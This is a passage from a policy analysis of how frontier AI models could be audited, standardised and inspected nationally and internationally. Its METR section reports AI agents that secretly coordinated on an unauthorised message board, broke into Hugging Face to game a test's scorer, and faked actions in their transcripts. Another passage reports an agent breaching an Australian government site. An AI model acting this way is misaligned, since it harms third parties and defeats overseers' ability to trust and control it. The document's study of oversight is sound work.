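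If an IVO decided that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the law had been in force in June, Lutnick could not have used that ground to take Mythos and Fable offline without a finding and an explanation, though he might still have argued that export controls served a different purpose.

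The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. A federal system that would take time to start could therefore replace an annual state audit. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable IVO was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and everyone used the full time allowed, those developers might not have an IVO until July 2028 or later.

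The federal rules would not apply to Tarn-3 at all. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Tarn-3's training used 1.2 × 10²⁵, about an eighth of that. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, whereas the European Commission can lower its own.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation gives some idea of what private examiners can do when a developer cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in METR, which worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the findings and the terms of the investigation.

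Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days at the end of July, starting on the evening of the day the parties agreed. OpenAI then invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in the middle of the month. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

The investigators saw evidence that no customer could have seen. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how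 the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The return visits made a difference. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 more broadly selected transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and an agent using that name had organised much of the work.

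OpenAI set the period that METR investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. METR also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

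Even within the agreed scope, the investigators could not check many things. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not question because OpenAI had shut it down. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not collect it themselves. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents, to analyse them. METR reported that the model made errors, often accepted the agents' view of events and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. METR also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked. The fakes it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more convincing ones.

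OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. METR kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. But METR admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

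An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be in a stronger position, since it could demand records and staff interviews and return without an invitation. It would also have to describe any serious limits on its access. But a legal right to access would not have reduced the time needed to read a thousand very long transcripts.

### Compulsory insurance and the problem of hired referees

The Institute for Law & AI objects that, under most IVO plans, developers would choose and pay their own examiners, as they will under the White House accord. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits ban fees that depend on the result, but Tarn could obey that ban and still replace a strict examiner the next year.

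Defenders of IVOs can reply that the FRONTIER Act makes it harder for a developer to suppress an unfavourable report, because the government receives it at the same time. A lenient IVO also risks losing its licence and all its other clients. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent of the industry. If these protections proved too weak, as similar ones sometimes have in other industries, the government could assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a levy. METR's experience suggests that some pressure would remain even then, since METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about the relationship.

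The Institute would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a weakness in Tarn-3 would have to pay if the model later shut down a hospital, so it would want a thorough examination before covering it. It could charge more for a dangerous model or refuse to insure it. Tarn could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money, whereas a lenient IVO could collect its fee and hope nothing went wrong.

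Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that they are excluding these risks from their policies and lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, but they have no comparable record for frontier models. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, so an insurer could not rely on most of its clients making no claims in a given year. Another post from the Institute for Law & AI, by an employee of the AI Underwriting Company, is more hopeful and describes several start-ups competing to price these risks and offer cover.

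Even a willing insurer considers only the losses it would have to pay. Suppose Tarn-3 has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and Tarn's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. An examination that cost $5 million and halved the risk would cut the expected damage by $50 million a year but the insurer's expected loss by only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it. A higher policy limit would help, but few insurers could afford one anywhere near $100 billion.

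CSIS suggests that the federal government should prepare to cover the catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot, much as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents. That might bring insurers back, but it would leave them with little reason to worry about the worst cases. CSIS therefore also wants licensed IVOs and a national database of AI incidents that insurers could use to set prices.

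Insurers and IVOs could work together. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would allow an insurance market to develop. If the insurer hired the IVO, Tarn would no longer choose who examines it, and the insurer would have a reason to reward careful work, at least up to the policy limit. Taxpayers or victims would bear any losses above that limit, so the government would still need to set the standard for the examination and read the results itself.

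## The case for standards bodies setting the test

A government scientist, a licensed auditor and an insurer's engineer would each need a standard to test Tarn-3 against. Supporters of standards bodies think the choice of standard matters more than the choice of examiner. If three auditors use their own methods and only one reports a danger, a reader cannot tell whether that auditor was more careful or used a harder test. If auditors in Seoul and Berlin used an agreed method to examine different models, a hospital could compare their results.

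AI auditors are a long way from this. The few existing frameworks for AI audits differ in scope, metrics and method, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) draws on interviews with auditors and catalogues the tools available to them. Tools for finding and managing standards were the largest group, with 184 entries, yet one auditor still had to piece together criteria from several standards. In 2023, Semafor reported that China had many competing test standards, which often gave different results.

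Farley and Lansang (2025) see financial auditing as a better model and want professional auditors to follow established standards under government oversight. Common rules should lead two accountants to much the same figure for a company's profit last year, even if they disagree about its prospects.

### How a standard is made

Most people who write standards are not employed by a standards body. An engineer who wants to take part applies to her national standards body, which in Luxembourg is ILNAS. According to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), members of its national AI committee can contribute to JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, and to SC 42, its counterpart at ISO and IEC.

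Experts write a draft in working groups, where they seek consensus, which means dealing with serious objections but not reaching unanimity. In Europe, the draft then goes to a public Enquiry, in which outsiders can comment and the national bodies vote. A second ballot, the Formal Vote, normally follows. ISO gives each participating country one vote and requires a two-thirds majority, while CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight. Companies have no vote, but their staff help write the drafts and sit on the national committees that decide how each country votes.

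EN 18286, the standard on quality management for the EU AI Act, shows how long standard-setting takes. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that JTC 21 had adopted the project by September 2024. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were preparing to open the Enquiry. Digital Policy Alert records that they adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October. The process took about two years, even though CEN and CENELEC were trying to hurry and the standard covers how companies organise their work, which changes much more slowly than what models can do.

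### How a voluntary document gains force

Standards are voluntary, but a law, a customer or a court can give companies a reason to follow them. In the EU, the Commission formally requests a standard and specifies the legal requirements it should cover. Once CEN and CENELEC have written the standard, the Commission checks the text and can cite it in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a company follows the cited standard, the burden of proof shifts to the authorities, who have to show that the company does not comply with those requirements.

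A harmonised standard also becomes part of EU law when it is cited in the Official Journal, as the European Commission accepted in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see such standards. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

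Elsewhere, a standard more often gains force through purchasing. A health ministry could refuse to buy from any developer without a particular certificate, or a hospital could write the standard into its contract with Tarn. If Tarn then ignored the standard, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, even though no statute mentioned it. A judge might also consider a standard when deciding whether Tarn had taken reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues think that pressure from customers, investors and insurers could serve as a stopgap until governments set formal requirements. But buyers and insurers may demand a certificate because it is available, without knowing whether it makes a model safer.

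### From the standard to the certificate

The most widely discussed international standard for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI. To meet it, Tarn would have to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide how to address them, audit itself, and correct any failures it found. Tarn would also define which parts of the company the management system covered. A buyer who saw only the certificate's logo might not realise that the certificate covered the customer-service product but not the team training the next frontier model.

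Tarn would hire a certifier to check all this, and somebody has to check the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reports that the British Standards Institution described hundreds of British firms already offering AI assurance when it launched the standard, which was meant to prevent a "wild west" of unchecked providers. A national accreditation body decides whether a certifier meets the requirements. Each EU country appoints one such body under a 2008 regulation. Accreditation bodies have their own harmonised standards, which the European Commission addressed in a February 2026 decision.

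| Who does the checking | What they check | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | The certifier | ISO/IEC 42006, among other standards |
| Certifier | Tarn's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Tarn | Tarn-3 | Tests and limits that Tarn has chosen |

This chain gives a buyer good reason to believe that a competent outsider examined Tarn's procedures. But only Tarn is required to test the model, and another layer of accreditation above the certifier would not change that.

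The American equivalent is looser. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance and does not lead to a certificate. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, Tarn would assign responsibility for risks, work out where they arise, measure them and then act on the results. Tarn would also decide how much risk is tolerable. NIST's later guidance covers testing in more detail. For example, a January 2025 draft on the misuse of powerful models includes advice on evaluating them for biological and cyber dangers. The draft could help a tester plan her work, but it does not set a pass mark.

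### The late European programme

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including quality management but also risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It made the request in 2023 and amended it in 2025, after the AI Act had become law.

JTC 21 missed its first deadline, in April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, then projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. The rules they were meant to support, however, would apply from August of that year. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the subject, a shortage of resources and a very large and diverse committee. Parts of the Act also had no international standard for JTC 21 to borrow from.

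CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures that the two bodies' governing boards adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then show them to the full working groups for final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the Formal Vote and leave any comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

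The law firm CMS reported that several members of JTC 21 warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their worry seems reasonable. If a national expert points out during the Enquiry that a test is faulty, companies might rely on the faulty version for years while the committee works on the correction. But companies without a standard have to interpret the law themselves, which can lead to worse mistakes.

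An EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to 2 August 2028. Its recitals give two reasons for the delay, the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if JTC 21 needs more time. The European Commission could write its own "common specifications" instead. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

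EN 18286 was the first of these standards to reach the Official Journal and, by early December 2026, apparently still the only one. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems who follow it can now presume that they comply with Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The standard changes very little for frontier models, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". The AI Act's high-risk rules concern AI systems for particular uses, such as recruitment or policing. A company that built a recruitment tool on Tarn-3 could use EN 18286, but that would not show whether Tarn-3 itself could help an attacker.

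The European Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems, and none of its ten areas is specifically about general-purpose models. Article 40 of the AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and developers who followed them would get the same presumption of compliance. But in its FAQ, as of May 2026, the Commission pointed these developers to the Code of Practice instead. If the Commission requested a general-purpose standard in January 2027 and JTC 21 worked as fast as it did on EN 18286, the standard would take effect in early 2029.

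The European programme also makes it less likely that results will be comparable across countries. ETUC reported that JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because it considered Europe's needs too specific. The European Commission likewise judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard's idea of "risk" differs from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A flaw that hurt patients but cost Tarn nothing might therefore look minor under ISO's definition and serious under the Act's. Tarn could meet both standards, but certificates based on different ideas of risk would not make its models easier to compare with anyone else's.

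### Testing a claim about biological weapons

Suppose Tarn claims that Tarn-3 gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. A certifier working from ISO/IEC 42001 would look for a risk assessment that covers this kind of misuse. She would ask who was responsible for it, whether Tarn had carried out the tests it planned, and what managers did with the results. If Tarn had planned a poor test, run it on schedule and filed the results correctly, she might find nothing wrong. She would not recruit novices or try to get past the model's safeguards, so her certificate could be accurate even if Tarn's claim was false.

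To check the claim itself, an auditor would need a performance standard, which sets out what the model must or must not do under stated conditions. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards is a fair guide to writing one. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, others should be able to reproduce the tests, and the requirements should apply to the product, not to its maker's competence or resources.

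Whoever writes the test would first have to define a novice. A person who left school at 16 and a chemistry graduate who has never grown a virus might both qualify, but they would need very different help. Choosing the task is just as difficult, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen. A harmless organism that requires similar laboratory skills might be a good substitute, if specialists agree on which skills matter. A written exam would be much cheaper, but it would measure what people know and might not show whether they can do the work.

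"Help" also implies a comparison. The standard could require comparing people who use Tarn-3 with people who have only a search engine, or with people who use an older AI model. The second comparison would make almost any new model look safer, since the older one may already be helpful. The standard would also have to specify whether the auditor tests the public version of Tarn-3, a version without safeguards, or both, and how much time and expert support she has to draw out the model's capabilities.

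They would also need to specify what Tarn tells the auditor beforehand. According to Semafor, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, shared few details of its approach when it examined Anthropic's models, to stay impartial. After seeing the results, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour by telling them more in advance.

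Even with all this settled, the result could still depend on the pass mark. Imagine that 100 novices attempt the task with the internet alone, and another 100 have Tarn-3 as well. Ten in the first group succeed, and 16 in the second. The difference is six percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a three-point drop in the success rate to a 15-point rise.

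- If the standard passes any model without a statistically clear effect, Tarn passes.
- If it requires Tarn to rule out an improvement of more than ten points, Tarn fails.

If Tarn repeated the experiment with 1,000 people in each group and got the same success rates, the margin of error would shrink to about three points, putting the improvement between roughly three and nine points. Tarn would now fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The second rule is better, because a company can pass the first by running a study too small to find anything. But somebody still has to choose the ten-point limit, which means deciding how much danger the public should accept. A committee of technical experts has no special right to make that decision. A government could set the limit and leave the committee to work out how to test whether companies meet it.

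The text of such a standard would have to be public, or at least available to every auditor, but the exact tasks would have to stay secret so that Tarn could not train Tarn-3 on them. A cleared laboratory could hold the tasks and replace them regularly. This would bring a government body such as AISI or CAISI back into a system meant to work with any competent examiner.

### Who sits on the committees

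Companies have an interest in how a standard defines a novice or sets a margin of error. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI standards. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

The European Commission replied that the work requires industry expertise and that companies will be the main users of the results. It also cited a survey that a JTC 21 group began in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure may understate industry's presence, because an independent consultant may have a technology company as a client. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body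 appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check either the survey or the complaint.

A count of members would not show how much influence each group has, because some can spend far more than others on taking part. A large developer can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for two years. ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year in EU operating grants for its work on all kinds of standards, and the European consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to contribute. Still, they have some influence in JTC 21. ANEC has experts in every working group, and an association of small businesses leads the one responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

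Secrecy makes the problem harder to judge. Under their code of conduct, participants protect each other's identities and affiliations, and CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders. According to the AI Standards Hub, until the first drafts went out for public comment, anyone without insider access had to rely on fragments from minutes and work plans. The Commission argues that drafts are not yet law and that publishing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the finished texts. But by the time a draft becomes law, it is too late to find out who wrote a weak test into it. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to do more about transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

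### Boards that keep revising the audit

A committee may also lock in a test too early. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards usually take years to change, while AI capabilities change in months. A standard written for chatbots might require an auditor to ask Tarn-3 questions and grade the answers. She could follow it perfectly and still miss what happens when a novice gives the model a camera, laboratory software and a week to plan.

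Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, consider more standards "actively harmful" because they expect a growing number of inconsistent documents that nobody follows. They propose permanent boards to govern how auditors work and to keep updating the methods as AI changes. If a board learned that novices had begun using Tarn-3 with laboratory software, it could add this to the required test without waiting for a new edition of a standard. They hope such boards would prevent "safety washing", in which a company uses an audit to look safer than it is.

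Brundage and colleagues want a similar institution to supervise the auditors too. It would accredit auditors, withdraw accreditation from poor ones, and fine the worst or refer them for enforcement. They compare it to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The institution could check an auditor's work by giving a second auditor the same access to Tarn-3 and asking it to repeat the audit. If the two disagreed, the institution would learn about the audit method as well as the auditors. A traditional standards committee rarely gets such evidence, because its main job ends when it publishes the standard.

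Frequent revision makes this year's results hard to compare with last year's. A board could reduce this problem by running the old and new versions of a test on the same few models. If Tarn-2 scored 20% on the old version and 35% on the new one, readers would know not to treat a similar rise for Tarn-3 as progress in the model. The board could also keep some parts fixed for years, such as the definition of a novice and the rules for reporting uncertainty, and change only the tasks, tools and instructions. Standards committees could write the fixed parts, which better suit their slower pace.

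A board would still face disputes over who writes the rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) raises that question about audit standards in general, and notes that experts disagree even on how to measure fairness, which is well studied. It also warns that New York City's law on bias audits gives auditors a reason to meet only the minimum requirements for independence, whether or not those requirements protect the quality of their work. If a board could change its methods every month, interested groups would have a reason to lobby it every month, and developers could afford to do so more easily than consumer groups. The board would also need legal authority over auditors, because otherwise they could choose other standards over its methods.

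## The case for an international inspector

No standards board has legal authority over auditors in every country. If one country's government ignored a board's methods, a hospital in another country could do little about it. Supporters of an international inspector want a body that can examine developers in every country, or at least the regulators that are supposed to supervise them.

Supporters of an international inspector argue first that AI can cause harm outside its developer's country. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An agent like this can do damage even in a country where nobody has bought it.

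Most countries also have no frontier developer of their own to inspect. They depend on tests by foreign developers or those developers' governments. Even Britain's well-funded institute lost access to American models for a time.

The third argument is that an inspector could show rivals whether each is keeping to an agreement. Suppose the United States and China agreed to hold back any model that could shut down a power grid until its safeguards had passed a test. Both would be safer if both complied, but a company that waited would fall behind if its rival secretly carried on. Without evidence of compliance, each side has reason to assume the other is cheating. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the AI race "is not a law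 of nature" and results from companies' choices. If he is right, a trusted inspector would make it easier for companies to choose differently.

This last argument requires the most from an inspector. A country worried about imported models might accept another government's honest test results, but a rival would want to check for itself.

### The network of national institutes

The nearest thing to an international examiner is a network of national ones. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with a mission statement and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

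In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities". The members had dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had from theirs.

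China is not a member, so the network cannot reassure the two leading rivals about each other. It does not seem to be trying to, since NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the United States' aims in taking part.

The network works mainly on methods. It completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and make results comparable. It overlaps with the work of ISO's committees, but it comes from people who run tests themselves.

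### How far the institutes' results differed

The network's first joint test shows why it concentrates on methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. One set contained school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer.

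| Institute | Maths: correct answers | Reading: F1 score (combines precision and recall) | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The gap in maths arose mostly because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to pick out the final number. They found this by sharing code and reading the transcripts together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

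The gap in reading scores was harder to remove because no institute had made a mistake. The Americans had spent longer finding instructions that suited Llama. If an international rule had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. These tests were also easy and well known. Institutes trying to get a model to attack a simulated network would face far more choices, so their results could differ more.

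The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, covered ten languages and used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the safety questions in every language, and an AI grader marked the answers. Fluent speakers at the other institutes checked the marking. They found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, and they sometimes disagreed about which answers were harmful. Britain led separate cybersecurity tests. The network warned readers not to treat any of the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025)).

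The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were harmful requests, while others included a harmless-looking file with a malicious instruction hidden in it. One model behaved safely about 46% of the time and the other about 23%.

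Those figures rest on human judgment, because the AI graders were unreliable. One grader disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In the cybersecurity tests, the choice of test affected success rates more than any setting the institutes varied. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts. An inspector who did not read the transcripts might have reported those failures as evidence that the model was harmless.

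The later exercises are less informative than the pilot about how far institutes differ, because the members divided the work instead of each repeating the whole test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined every member's documented role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

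This matters for countries that hope the network will free them from relying on others. A Kenyan official can now point to fraud tasks that reflect risks in Kenya, but may still need Singapore to run them. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise by November 2026.

### The scientific panel and the safety report

Two other international projects assess evidence without producing much of their own. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Its task is to summarise existing research each year without telling governments what to do.

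The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. About a hundred experts contributed to the first edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Some 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to the report's advisory panel. Chinese and American specialists have therefore already worked on a shared account of the risks, which the network of institutes cannot offer.

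Neither body can make Tarn hand over a model or a log. If Tarn's own tests are poor and nobody else has tested Tarn-3, these experts can say only that the evidence is weak. Their role resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research on emissions but does not inspect power stations.

### How nuclear inspectors count

People who want stronger oversight of AI often propose an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, member countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

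The core of the system is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap. The agency treats eight kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. At the largest plants, normal measurement error can exceed eight kilograms over a year, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and frequent visits.

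Bookkeeping covers only the nuclear material a country declares. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information in the countries that accept it.

Inspectors cannot account for AI models as they do for nuclear material. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Tarn-3's 100 billion parameters would take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who confirmed that the weights were still on Tarn's servers would not know how many copies existed elsewhere.

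AI capability also lacks a standard unit like the kilogram. Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same amount in any laboratory, but in the joint tests, a model's score changed with the instructions it received.

The IAEA has a political weakness too. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. When the agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports this to the Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes. An AI agency with these rules would mostly inspect countries without a frontier developer.

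### What counting chips could show

Specialised chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

An inspector could do a rough calculation from a count. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Tarn-3's training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations:

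1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

Training a model the size of Tarn-3 takes about 35 days with 10,000 chips, but nine and a half years with 100. A country that had agreed not to train anything larger could therefore give its rivals some reassurance by showing where its chips were and what they were being used for.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check how an owner is using its chips, which counting them would not show. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the log matched the saved records. They would also track chip sales to stop anyone from building up a large unmonitored stock. If this worked, a developer could show how much computing a run had used without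 publishing the model.

It would still be difficult to make the records tamper-proof and to account for the chips already sold. The method is much better at detecting when a model is being trained than when it is being used. A single server with eight modern chips could run a stolen copy of Tarn-3, and no inspector could watch every such server. Improved training methods would also gradually weaken any limit based on computing power, as they weaken the EU's threshold.

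Even perfect records would not show whether Tarn-3 could attack a hospital or whether its safeguards worked. Hardware checks could support a treaty that limits the size of training runs, or help inspectors choose which models to examine, but they could not replace the examination.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different model, in which an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. Its staff would check whether Tarn's country had adequate rules, a competent regulator and a record of enforcement, but they might never see Tarn-3 itself.

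Trade restrictions would pressure countries to comply. Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Aviation has a similar system, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of their airlines and individual countries can act on poor oversight. In 2021, the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the country's rating in 2023.

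This would avoid some of the problems with an AI version of the IAEA. Foreign inspectors would not need Tarn's weights, and each country could write its own laws as long as they met the minimum. It would also expose gaps in existing arrangements. If certification required a legal right to examine models before release, Britain and the United States would have failed in early December 2026. The EU would have had the law but might have struggled to show that about 36 people could enforce it.

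A foreign hospital would learn even less about Tarn-3 from a country's certificate than from a certificate for Tarn's management system. The plan also works only if members can shut out an uncertified country without serious harm to themselves. They could probably do that to a small country, but a ban on American products that rely on AI would cover much of the software that European companies and governments use every day, so the threat would not be very believable. As its title indicates, the proposal also leaves out military AI, although the same model can repair a company's software and attack an enemy's.

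### Sovereignty and secrecy

The American objection to an international inspector is partly about who would control it. Voters can hold an elected government accountable for blocking a model, but they would have much less influence over an international official. The country with the best models would also give up the most. Countries that accepted nuclear inspections got help with civilian nuclear power in return, but it is less obvious what the United States would get for opening its leading companies to foreign inspectors. The best offer might be equal access to Chinese developers, which no other kind of auditor could provide.

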